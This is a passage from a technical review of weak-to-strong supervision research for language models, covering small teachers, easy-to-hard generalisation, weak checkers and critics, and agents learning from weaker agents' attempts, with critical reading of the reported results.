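The timing of the extra weight also mattered. When the researchers enlarged only the updates that agreed with the teacher, scores rose quickly, then fell as the student's answers grew toward the length limit. Enlarging only the updates that opposed the teacher drove scores close to zero. The full method enlarges the agreeing updates from the start and gradually adds weight to the opposing ones over the first 30 to 75 training steps.

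When all eight solutions receive the same reward, the gradient is zero, so the method has nothing to enlarge. This happened often with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that rarely gave a valid answer to the truth-teller puzzles. The student stayed below 20% with this method but reached 40.5% by imitating an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

The shift can also pass on an unhelpful habit. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, training had made the teacher's answers much shorter. The student's answers became shorter too, and its score levelled off at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues instead measured the shift starting from a later version of the teacher, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

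### How much do verified answers add?

Direct-OPD and the proxy teacher need no correct answers while the student trains, so a developer could use them on problems without an answer key. Reverse distillation needs a checker for every attempt. Park and colleagues compared these methods on AIME 2024 and two logic tasks, where the teacher averaged 44.0% and the untrained student 13.2%:

| Method | Correct answers used in the student's training? | Average score |
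|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | No | 37.8 |
| Imitation | No | 45.7 |
| Proxy teacher | No | 49.2 |
| Rewards only | Yes | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | Yes | 48.6 |
| Rewards, with the teacher's solutions mixed in early | Yes | 54.2 |
| Reverse distillation | Yes | 60.8 |

Combining rewards with the policy shift worked much better than either alone. The low score for Direct-OPD is weaker evidence about its value for a stronger student, because this student started far behind its teacher and even imitation helped it a great deal. Park and colleagues also took the penalty settings from the original paper, although the best setting varies between pairs. They started α at 2.5, which raises the small model's probability ratio to the power 0.4. The proxy teacher uses the full ratio, so this difference alone would make Direct-OPD slower.

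The strong result from mixing in the teacher's solutions suggests that a small model can also help by giving the student something different to try. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this without any policy shift. On 1,763 mathematics problems, the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 58.3%, and the helper, a Gemma model of the same size, scored 40.7%.

The student wrote the first 50 tokens of a solution. The helper then proposed six continuations of eight tokens each, and the student proposed two more. The student completed the solution from each one, and a program checked the answers. Training then made the eight-token continuations that led to correct answers more likely.

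The trained student scored 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of samples and 61.9% when the student proposed all eight continuations itself. By the last comparison, the helper added 2.3 points, or about 40 problems. The gain came from unfamiliar openings rather than better mathematics, so a helper that is different but not weaker might do as well.

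## Can a weak model help by checking or criticising instead of solving?

Checkers trained only on easy problems can improve a model's answers to harder ones, though training the model against such a checker has added little on the hard problems. Strong models also tend to answer better after a weak model has criticised their first attempt, but the main experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the criticism or only from the chance to revise.

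### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking is generally easier than solving, a weak model could supervise work that it could not produce. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A checker can also examine a mathematical solution one step at a time. But a long argument has no equally simple check, and seeing that a step is wrong may require understanding the whole approach, which could take as much ability as solving the problem.

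*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares solving and criticising in a single model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received 85 wrong solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, all to problems that the larger model usually solved. Starting from scratch, the larger model got 82% right. When continuing from late in the smaller model's solution, it got only 29% right, and 35% of its continuations ended in the smaller model's wrong answer. It did much better when asked to list the errors instead. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, even at points from which it almost never reached the right answer.

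So a model can recognise errors that it would otherwise carry forward. But the checker here was the stronger model. All the solutions were also wrong, so the test doesn't show how often the checker would find fault with correct work. Nor does it measure how many errors the checker missed.

In *Critique-Coder* (2025), however, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to critique code did not improve its programming results by using its own critiques. It wrote ten solutions to each problem and then 64 critiques of each solution.

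### Supervising only the easy problems

Weak-to-strong experiments usually give the student unreliable labels on hard tasks. Another option, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to give it reliable labels on easy tasks and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. For example, someone who can't mark university physics may still be able to mark school physics correctly.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama2-70b. They gave it up to ten easy examples in its prompt, or trained it on 160, and tested it on hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

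$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three scores are on hard questions. Like the measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, SGR starts from the model's untrained score.

With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on school science, university science, general knowledge and GSM8K. Easy data can even be better if hard questions are harder to label. On the university science questions, the model learned more from easy examples with 10% of labels wrong than from hard examples with 20% wrong.

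The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For university science questions, the SGR was 74% with US eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples work mostly by elicitation.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer when they measured difficulty by what models get wrong. They used the results of several thousand models on six benchmarks and a formula from educational testing:

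$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting the formula to all the results gives every question a difficulty score. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten groups by this score, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the gap in difficulty was larger, training sometimes made the model worse.

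The two results can be reconciled. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little connection with difficulty for models, so many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may have been easy for Llama2-70b. Human difficulty still matters for supervision because it determines which questions people can label. But the model needs the most help with questions that are hard for both people and the model, and the later results on those questions are discouraging.

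The later experiment never tests a model on new questions from the group it trained on, so it has no score for hard training data on equally hard questions. Some of the poor results may be because fine-tuning on a small group of questions helps little at any level. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any group made almost no difference.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers can tell whether training on easy tasks has carried over to hard ones only if they can evaluate the hard tasks, but the method is meant for tasks they can't evaluate.

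### Checkers trained on easier mathematics

Kordi and colleagues tested only models that answer questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a checker generalises to harder problems better than a solver does. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained solvers and checkers with 7 or 34 billion parameters on solutions and correct answers to the easy problems only. They also trained the main checkers on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong.

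The solver makes many attempts at a problem, and the checker scores every step of each attempt. Each attempt then gets a vote, weighted by the product of its step scores. Suppose three attempts answer 12, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer 15, with weights of 0.8 and 0.7. A plain majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.5 to 0.7.

Weighted voting consistently beat a plain majority vote, and by more on the hard problems. With the checker ranking 1,024 attempts, the 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on all of MATH, compared with at most 46.0% for a plain vote over 256 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter checker also improved the 34-billion-parameter solver's results, so a smaller model can help a larger one. However, the small checker was passing on reliable human judgement about easier problems.

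The checker can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so the solver can practise on hard problems without an answer key. The gains on hard problems were small. After fine-tuning on easy solutions, the 7-billion-parameter solver got 12.2% of the hard test problems right. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards for correct answers, raised this to 14.1%. Adding the hard problems and the checker's rewards raised it to 14.9%, which is about two more of the roughly 260 problems. On the easy problems, the score rose from 28.2% to 45.4% over the same stages.

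Sun and colleagues highlight that their best 7-billion-parameter solver scored 34.0%, beating an earlier one trained on all five levels, which scored 33.0%. The difference is five problems out of 500. Correct answers to hard problems also had some influence, because the researchers used a validation set from all five levels to choose which version of each model to keep.

The approach also worked in programming, with a checker trained on introductory problems. With one attempt per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver passed every test on 3.3% of interview-level problems and none of the 100 competition problems. When the checker chose from sixteen attempts per problem, these figures rose to 10.7% and 3%.

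### Can noisy labels train a step checker?

Marking individual steps by hand is expensive. A cheaper method has a model continue from each step several times and labels the step good if enough continuations reach the known final answer. This measures how often the model succeeds from that step, not whether the step is correct. The labels can therefore be wrong, because a capable model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a sound step.

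In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter checker on human step labels and another on automatic ones. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the checker trained on human labels scored 57.5 and the one trained on automatic labels scored 25.3. They were almost equal on school problems (61.2 and 60.3), but on the hardest set the checker trained on automatic labels scored only 4.1, compared with 51.0 for the other.

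Yet the two checkers were equally good at choosing among 64 solutions by a weak solver. Each raised the solver's accuracy on MATH to 47.2%, compared with 36.2% for a majority vote. A checker can apparently pick good answers without being able to find the mistakes in bad ones. Combining both kinds of label raised accuracy further, to 52.6%. With the strongest of the three solvers, however, the combined checker scored 82.4%, below the 84.0% from a majority vote.

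In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to get more from noisy labels in biology, where few reasoning steps have been labelled by experts. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a type of human cell changes the activity of another. A 32-billion-parameter model judged every step in 351,000 reasoning traces under three prompts, and smaller models tried to complete the reasoning from each step. The majority verdict became the step's label.

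Both kinds of labeller had access to correct final answers. The checker that learned from the labels had 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the judge. "Weak" therefore refers to noise in the labels, and the experiment doesn't test whether a less capable model can train a more capable one.

Chan and colleagues measured a label's reliability by how far the labellers agreed on the step, calculated as 1 minus the variance of their 0-or-1 labels. As a second measure, they averaged this figure over the 20 most similar steps. They then selected 100,000 traces with a balanced mix of agreed and disputed steps.

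The checker had to choose the best of eight answers about a type of cell it had not seen in training. Scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A single answer scored 53.2 and a majority vote 55.6. The checker's choices scored 64.0 when it was trained on all the traces and about 64.5 when it was trained on the selected ones.

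Keeping only the labels that were reliable by both measures (about 62%) also gave a score near 64, so filtering reduced the amount of data needed but hardly improved the checker. With a different solver, the full set scored slightly higher, at 70.6 compared with 68.4 to 69.7 for the selected traces.

### Criticism from a weaker model

A critic may have an easier task than a checker, because it doesn't need to reach a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak model can help by pointing the strong model in a useful direction, such as towards a missing condition or a case to check. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it.

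The strong model on AIME was Qwen3-8B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic from the same family. On the other two benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model had a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 in per cent:

| Method | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
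|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 71.7 / 86.7 | 50.5 / 83.8 | 61.6 / 77.8 |
| Weak critique, then revision | 75.0 / 90.0 | 52.0 / 90.4 | 72.1 / 90.8 |
| Best critique, reused | – | 51.5 / 92.4 | 73.8 / 90.9 |
| Random critique, reused | – | 52.0 / 87.4 | 71.3 / 88.5 |
| Worst critique, reused | – | 51.5 / 83.3 | 68.3 / 88.0 |

The pass@1 gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The critic alone scored only 40.0% on these problems, so the gain would be a clear weak-to-strong result if it held up on a larger test. On GPQA Diamond, the gain is about three questions out of 198. The larger pass@16 gain there means little, because anything that makes the answers more varied will raise that score, and even sixteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 99% of the time.

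Only the gain on IFEval is large. Jin and colleagues don't report the critic's own score on that benchmark, so it isn't clear that the critic was the weaker model at following instructions.

### Is it the criticism or the second attempt?

Each revised answer requires an extra call to the strong model. On AIME, at least one of two independent attempts was correct 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for one revised answer. This comparison favours the independent attempts, since someone would still have to pick the right one. On IFEval, a single revised answer did about as well as the best of four unrevised ones, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

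Revising may still explain much of the gain. A model that rereads its response alongside the instructions may notice that it has exceeded the word limit, whatever the critic wrote. Even with the worst critiques, the score after revision was 68.3%, which keeps 6.7 of the 10.5 points gained. Jin and colleagues looked for the worst critique of each question by finding one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Where none existed, they must have used another, so many of the "worst" critiques may have been harmless or even helpful.

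Jin and colleagues did not run the necessary control, in which the strong model revises without a critique. *DeFAb* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for a study of scientific reasoning, with one revision in each condition but feedback in only one of them.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested revision with and without a separate critic. Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters revised their own answers in five kinds of task, including mathematics and code, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the original. Revisions made without a critic had an average preference score of 72.6%, counting a tie as half a win. With five ready-made critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the scores ranged from 63.6% to 75.8%, and only two of the critics led to higher scores than revising without one.

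Yu and colleagues then trained the critics, rewarding critiques that led to better revisions. The scores rose to between 78.8% and 84.3%, so a small critic can improve results more than a second attempt alone. But a 72-billion-parameter model judged the revisions during training, so the critics learned from a much stronger model. The averages also include revisions by models no larger than their critics.

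Generic feedback can also help a good deal. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* includes a training method in which the larger model criticises the smaller one's wrong solutions and the smaller one rewrites them. This improved the smaller model's average score by 4.6 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. Replacing the specific critique and the correct answer with generic feedback reduced this gain by only 1.5 points. But the method uses an answer key to select wrong solutions for rewriting, so the smaller model received even generic feedback only when its solution was wrong.

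The content of the feedback mattered more in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), where GPT-4 criticised GPT-3's attempts to detect lies. Replacing the criticism with the words "No feedback." left only a slight improvement. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3, but *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that in writing tasks, larger critics did not reliably lead to better revisions, and that the same critique could help one model more than another.

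### Training the strong model on weak criticism

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to do without the critic, in a method they call on-policy critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises its answers. A critique survives only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
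3. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the surviving critique and assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in the original answer.
4. Training moves the strong model toward those probabilities without showing it the critique.

This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the strong model, and only the teacher sees the critique. If the critique warns about a missed condition, the teacher should give a lower probability to the token where the answer goes wrong. The strong model learns to lower that probability without seeing the critique.

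The filter requires someone to know whether the revised answer is correct. A developer with that knowledge could also use ordinary reinforcement learning, but Jin and colleagues did not compare the two. A critique can also pass the correctness check without improving anything, if the original answer was already right and stays right after revision. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a 12.3% gain for a strong model that learned from a weaker model's revisions, but the weaker model made those revisions using critiques based on the correct answers.

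On IFEval, critique distillation raised the strong model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%. The score fell to 64.8% partway through training before recovering. The critic had first trained on 2,500 example responses, so it also had some outside help.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model criticised a 4-billion-parameter one on science questions. The 129 training questions and 121 test questions all came from the part of GPQA outside the Diamond set. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% after the tenth. The peak gain corresponds to about five more correct answers on the test set, and the final gain to about one.

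Jin and colleagues report the peak average accuracy, which they found using the same 121 questions. They present it alongside a rise in pass@8 from 70.3% to 76.9%, but the 76.9% comes from the last round, when average accuracy had already fallen from that peak.

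## Can a strong agent learn from a weak agent's attempts, including its failures?

A strong agent can improve by learning from a weaker agent's attempts at shopping, science and household tasks. The evidence comes mainly from one study, in which the test environments scored every attempt. That study did not test whether the strong agent could have learned as much from its own attempts. The study's most successful method used the weak agent's failures only to decide which attempts to imitate.

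### What changes when a model acts

A model solving a mathematics problem writes its solution without interruption, whereas an agent takes an action, such as clicking on a product, and then reads an observation, such as the product's page, before choosing its next action. An early mistake therefore changes what the agent sees afterwards as well as what it does. Many environments give a single score at the end of the task, and working out which actions raised or lowered that score is called credit assignment.

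*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated shop. The instruction was to buy a hair treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than $40. One agent searched, opened a suitable product and bought it, scoring 0.5 out of 1. Another agent ran the same search and opened the same product, but selected the "3pcs" option before buying and scored 1. The attempts differ by one click, but nobody could tell from the 0.5 alone that the missing click was the problem.

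The shop, WebShop, has over 1.1 million real products taken from Amazon (*WebShop*, 2022). An agent's score depends on how well its purchase matches the instruction. Researchers often use WebShop alongside two other text-based environments. In ScienceWorld, the agent does school science tasks, such as boiling a substance or building a circuit, and earns partial scores for completing subgoals. In AlfWorld, it does household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, and scores 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Both have test tasks that differ from the training tasks. For example, an agent trained to boil water may be tested on boiling lead.

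The demonstrations that Song and colleagues collected average about 5 turns in WebShop, 10 in AlfWorld and 14 in ScienceWorld. Credit assignment is harder in the longer tasks because more actions could have caused a failure.

### Merging attempts into a tree

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues used a weak agent's attempts to train a stronger one:

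1. They fine-tuned the weak agent on expert demonstrations.
2. The weak agent attempted each training task several times, with some randomness in its choices, and the environment scored every attempt.
3. They merged the attempts at each task into a tree. Attempts share a branch for as long as they take identical actions after similar observations, and split where their actions differ.
4. They trained the strong agent either on pairs of attempts that split at one decision, or on paths that a search algorithm picked from the tree.

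Suppose the task is to buy a blue cotton shirt in medium. The weak agent makes four attempts, all starting with the same search. The tree looks like this, with average scores in brackets:

- search for "blue cotton shirt" (0.525)
  - open a cotton shirt (0.75)
    - select medium, then buy (1.0)
    - buy immediately (0.5)
  - open a polyester shirt (0.3)
    - select medium, then buy (0.4)
    - buy immediately (0.2)

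At each fork, the branch with the higher average becomes the preferred option in a pair used for direct preference optimisation. On the cotton shirt's page, the pair favours selecting a size over buying immediately. A random pair could be misleading. For example, the attempt that bought the cotton shirt without selecting a size scored 0.5, and the attempt that selected a size for the polyester shirt scored 0.4. Training on that pair would favour choosing the right shirt but also skipping the size.

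The other method runs Monte Carlo tree search on the finished tree, without any new attempts. It then follows the branch with the highest average at each fork, which here leads to the attempt that scored 1.0. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the strong agent to reproduce this path. On WebShop, building the tree took 0.41 seconds and 100 rounds of search took 0.23 seconds.

The search can only choose among the original attempts, although Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best steps. Attempts merge only while their actions are identical, so every complete path through the tree has the same actions as one of the original attempts. With enough rounds, the search should usually settle on the attempt with the highest score. Picking that attempt directly would be simpler, but Ye and colleagues do not report how the two methods compare.

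### Results with Llama and Qwen agents

The main experiment used Llama2-7B as the weak agent and Llama2-13B as the strong one. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Agent and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak agent, demonstrations* | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent, demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong agent, demonstrations and pairs from its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
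| Strong agent, demonstrations, best of eight attempts | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Strong agent, tree pairs from the weak agent | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, tree search on the weak agent's attempts | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| *Ceiling* | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling is the score of the strong agent trained first on demonstrations and then on pairs that favour a demonstration over one of its own attempts. With tree search, the performance gap recovered (PGR) on WebShop is (56.9 − 47.1) / (58.3 − 47.1), or 88%. It is 89% on AlfWorld and 108% on ScienceWorld.

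These figures overstate the weak agent's contribution, because the strong agent trained only on demonstrations already has a PGR of 35% on WebShop, 47% on AlfWorld and 79% on ScienceWorld without learning anything from the weak agent. Tree search added between 4.6 and 6.0 points over that agent. This is still a substantial gain, and on WebShop and AlfWorld it closes about 80% of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

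Ye and colleagues also report WebShop success rates of 87% to 99%. They must define success differently from Song and colleagues, who count only perfect scores, because an agent that averages 47 out of 100 can't score perfectly on 87% of its tasks. The average scores are more informative.

Other models gave similar results:

| Strong agent and its teacher | Environment | Teacher | Strong agent, demonstrations | Tree pairs | Tree search |
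|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, taught by Llama2-13B | WebShop | 51.0 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, taught by Llama2-13B | ScienceWorld | 53.6 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama3-8B, taught by Llama2-13B | AlfWorld | 51.5 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, taught by Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 65.5 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, taught by Qwen2.5-7B | AlfWorld | 58.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 |

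Llama3-8B is smaller than its teacher but newer and more capable. Trained on demonstrations alone, it scored six to ten points higher than the teacher, yet learning from the teacher's attempts still improved its score. Its WebShop score rose less when the weaker Llama2-7B was the teacher, reaching 61.3 with tree pairs and 63.7 with tree search. Llama2-70B gained about five points from tree search in each environment.

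However, the scores are low for these environments. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B scored 63.1 on WebShop and 67.2 on new AlfWorld tasks after training only on demonstrations. Both scores are higher than every Llama2-13B result in the main experiment, including the ceiling. Ye and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference. If their demonstration-trained agents had not finished learning the tasks, some of the gain from tree search may come from further training.

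### How much do the tree and the failures add?

Ye and colleagues tested the value of the forks by training Llama3-8B on random pairs of complete attempts, ranked by score. On AlfWorld's 134 test tasks, the model scored 60.4 (81 tasks completed) with random pairs, 61.9 (83 tasks) with tree pairs, and 59.7 (80 tasks) with demonstrations alone. These differences are far too small to show that the forks matter. The result for tree search, which completed 88 tasks, differed more from the others.

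The paper also reports that both tree methods significantly outperformed the demonstration-trained strong agent over five runs with different random seeds (p = 0.0003 for tree pairs and 0.0001 for tree search). The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky training run, but the small number of test tasks still leaves some uncertainty.

An experiment by Song and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that pairs differing at a single decision are better than pairs of complete attempts. Their agent followed a demonstration up to a certain step and then continued by itself. The researchers paired its next action with the demonstrator's and used the final scores to decide which was better. Training on these pairs reduced the agent's WebShop score from 63.1 to 8.3, or to 62.8 with gentler settings, whereas training on pairs of complete attempts raised it to 67.4. Song and colleagues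 suggest that the final score doesn't accurately measure the quality of a single action.

A tree can average the scores of several attempts that took the same action, but many branches will contain only one attempt. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this problem in an agent's own attempts. Comparing only steps with exactly the same history left 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of AlfWorld steps without a signal, because either no other attempt shared the step's history or the outcomes were equal.

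Of the two methods, only tree pairs train the strong agent directly on failures, as the worse half of a pair. With Ye and colleagues' standard settings, tree pairs scored 0.5 to 4.5 points higher than demonstrations alone for every combination of agents and environment tested. Tree search did better than tree pairs in each case, although it trains the agent only to imitate the chosen attempts. Ye and colleagues did not repeat the experiments without the failures, so it is unclear how much the strong agent learns from them.

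Collecting more attempts helped only up to a point. On ScienceWorld, tree search scored 57.6 with five attempts per task, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven. AlfWorld scores also fell with more than seven attempts, and WebShop scores declined similarly. This is surprising, because an extra attempt cannot lower the best score available for a task. The drop may be due to chance, or the search may not reliably find the best attempt. The main table reports 58.2, the best of these ScienceWorld results, so it may overstate what the method usually achieves.

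### What the theorem assumes

Ye and colleagues also argue mathematically that training on tree pairs can produce a better strong agent than training on demonstrations. They assume that the strong model could learn some better policy (a way of choosing actions) and that this policy ranks every pair correctly. According to their Theorem 1, the performance gap between the trained agent and the better policy shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but is larger when that policy is very different from the weak agent's. If the gap is small enough, the agent trained on pairs beats the one trained on demonstrations.

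The argument depends on the assumption that the pairs are informative, which the proof expresses as

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi) \le \zeta\,\big(L(\pi) - L(\pi^*)\big)$$

where R is a policy's expected score, L is its loss on the pairs, π\* is the better policy, π is the policy in training and ζ is a positive constant. This means that a policy that ranks the pairs almost as well as π\* must also act almost as well. But whether learning to rank recorded attempts makes an agent act better is the main thing the theorem needs to establish, and the proof takes it for granted. The theorem also applies only to tree pairs, while tree search gave the better results.

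Another assumption is that the weak agent explores widely enough to produce some good attempts. If it never tries an action that a task requires, that action will not be in the tree. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that small models often explore poorly. Given 100 steps to explore an environment freely, Qwen2.5-7B reached 22.2% of the checkpoints and Qwen3-4B reached 28.5%. They frequently got stuck in loops or stopped early. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage to 18.8%.

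The penalty in Ye and colleagues' loss measures distance from the *weak* agent, so without informative pairs it would pull the strong agent toward the weak one. They argue instead that uninformative pairs would do no harm, because the penalty would leave the strong agent as good as it was after demonstrations. Their ScienceWorld results fit a pull toward the weak agent. When they raised β, the penalty's weight, from 0.1 to 0.5, the strong agent's score fell from 54.9 to 49.2, below the 53.6 it reached with demonstrations alone.

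### Would the strong agent's own attempts have worked as well?

Ye and colleagues' method uses two kinds of verified information, although they describe it as purely weak supervision. The environment's scores determine which attempts the strong agent learns to prefer or imitate, and the weak agent first learned the tasks from expert demonstrations. Such demonstrations matter a great deal, since without them Song and colleagues' Llama2-7B scored 17.9 on WebShop, 3.1 on new ScienceWorld tasks and 0 on AlfWorld.

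Those demonstrations came from people, GPT-4 and a search algorithm, and GPT-4 also wrote the reasoning for each step. Ye and colleagues use the same set-up, so a much stronger model probably influenced their weak agents too.

The paper doesn't explicitly state whether the strong agent had trained on demonstrations before it learned from the tree. It describes the method as an update that improves on the demonstration-trained agent, which suggests that the strong agent had. If so, the weak agent's attempts supplemented expert supervision. The result would be more impressive if the strong agent had started without demonstrations, because the weak agent's attempts would then have replaced them.

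Ye and colleagues didn't apply the tree method to the strong agent's own attempts, which is the most important missing comparison. They did train the strong agent on pairs from its own attempts, but without a tree. It scored 0.5 to 2.3 points lower than with tree pairs from the weak agent, and 3.3 to 4.9 points lower than with tree search. Both the source of the attempts and the way of using them changed, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the improvement.

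Agents can learn from their own scored attempts. Song and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on its own successful WebShop attempts, without demonstrations, and raised its score from 17.9 to 48.4. Also training it on pairs of its better and worse attempts raised the score to 51.2.

Several reinforcement learning methods also assign credit by comparing an agent's own attempts, so they don't need a weak teacher. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares the actions that an agent took from the same state in different attempts. *PTGPO* (2026) reports that a small Qwen2.5 model trained this way completed about 85% of AlfWorld tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-4o without such training. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* builds trees of attempts that share opening steps, much like those of Ye and colleagues.

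A weak agent might still be useful if its attempts take less computing or are more varied. Picking the best of eight attempts raised the strong agent's WebShop score by only 1.3 points, so its attempts may have been very similar. Running the tree method on equal numbers of attempts from each agent, and then on the attempts each can produce with the same amount of computing, would show whether either advantage matters.

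### Tiny networks as scouts

Few studies train stronger agents on weak agents' attempts. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the dominant pattern as a student imitating a strong teacher's actions, which the survey *Deep Research* (2025) calls strong-to-weak distillation. Park and colleagues used small teachers to train visual agents, but those teachers passed on a policy shift rather than recorded attempts.

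Only one other study appears to test the reverse direction with recorded attempts. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used neural networks with about 10,000 parameters as "scouts" for language models. Each scout learned a game, such as Sudoku, by trial and error. The researchers converted its attempts into text, fine-tuned a language model on them, and then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

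A fully trained scout is not a weak teacher in the usual sense, because it plays its game much better than the untrained language model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried scouts that they had stopped after 10% of their training. The language model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the tasks were a 2×2 Rubik's cube scrambled with three turns and a 4×4 Sudoku. Success rates are in per cent:

| Agent and training | Rubik's cube | Sudoku |
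|---|---|---|
| *Undertrained scout* | 34 | 55 |
| Language model, untrained | 4 | 0 |
| Language model, reinforcement learning only | 14 | 6 |
| Language model, imitation of the scout | 27 | 42 |
| Language model, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 60 | 98 |

After imitating the scout, the language model still performed worse than it did, and surpassed it only after practising with rewards from the environment. But practice alone achieved little. A model that almost never succeeds receives very few rewards to learn from, and imitating even a mediocre scout gave the language model a better starting point.

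This is stronger evidence that a weak agent's attempts can matter, because Wang and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning without those attempts. But the evidence comes from a student that started with almost no ability at the task, whereas the strong agents that Ye and colleagues trained on demonstrations were already better than their teachers.

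## Can a small model direct a larger one?

A trained small model can improve a larger one's results by choosing the prompts, the number of steps, and which tools and checks to use. The large model stays fixed and does most of the difficult work. In almost every experiment, the small model was trained to do this using graded answers, which probably explains why it can do better than a strong model that directs itself without such training.

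Llama2-7B directed GPT-4o in a simple version of this arrangement by preparing reasoning outlines for it, but received no feedback on how GPT-4o performed with them. In the newer methods, the large model's results influence the small model's decisions.

### Workflows written as code

Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write workflows for stronger models. A workflow here is a Python function that calls the strong model one or more times and returns an answer. The researchers fixed only the function's input and output and supplied a few helper functions, for example to run code. The small model chose everything else, including the prompts, the number of attempts and the way to combine them. It worked in rounds:

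1. The small model reads the task description, an earlier workflow and that workflow's results. It writes a short analysis and then a new workflow.
2. The workflow runs on one validation problem. If it crashes, the small model sees the error message and has up to three chances to fix the code.
3. The strong model runs the workflow on a set of validation problems with known answers.
4. The small model receives the accuracy and some of the problems that the strong model got wrong, together with the correct answers, and starts the next round.

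For a set of school problems in several languages, this process produced a workflow in which the strong model translates each problem into English and writes several programs to solve it. The answer is chosen by majority vote over the programs' results. If the programs fail, the strong model reasons in words instead.

### Learning which revisions help

Nie and colleagues treat the rounds as a multi-turn decision problem, because each workflow changes what the small model sees next. The state is the task description plus the recent workflows and their results. The action is the analysis and the new workflow. The reward is 1 if the workflow's validation accuracy is the highest so far, 0.5 if it beats the previous workflow's but not the highest, and 0 otherwise. If accuracy starts at 50% and the next three workflows reach 60%, 55% and 58%, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5.

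Running workflows is slow, so the researchers collected the training data in advance. The untrained small model wrote five candidates in each round, and the best one carried over to the next. This produced 212 short sequences of one or two rounds for the main experiment. Training then maximises

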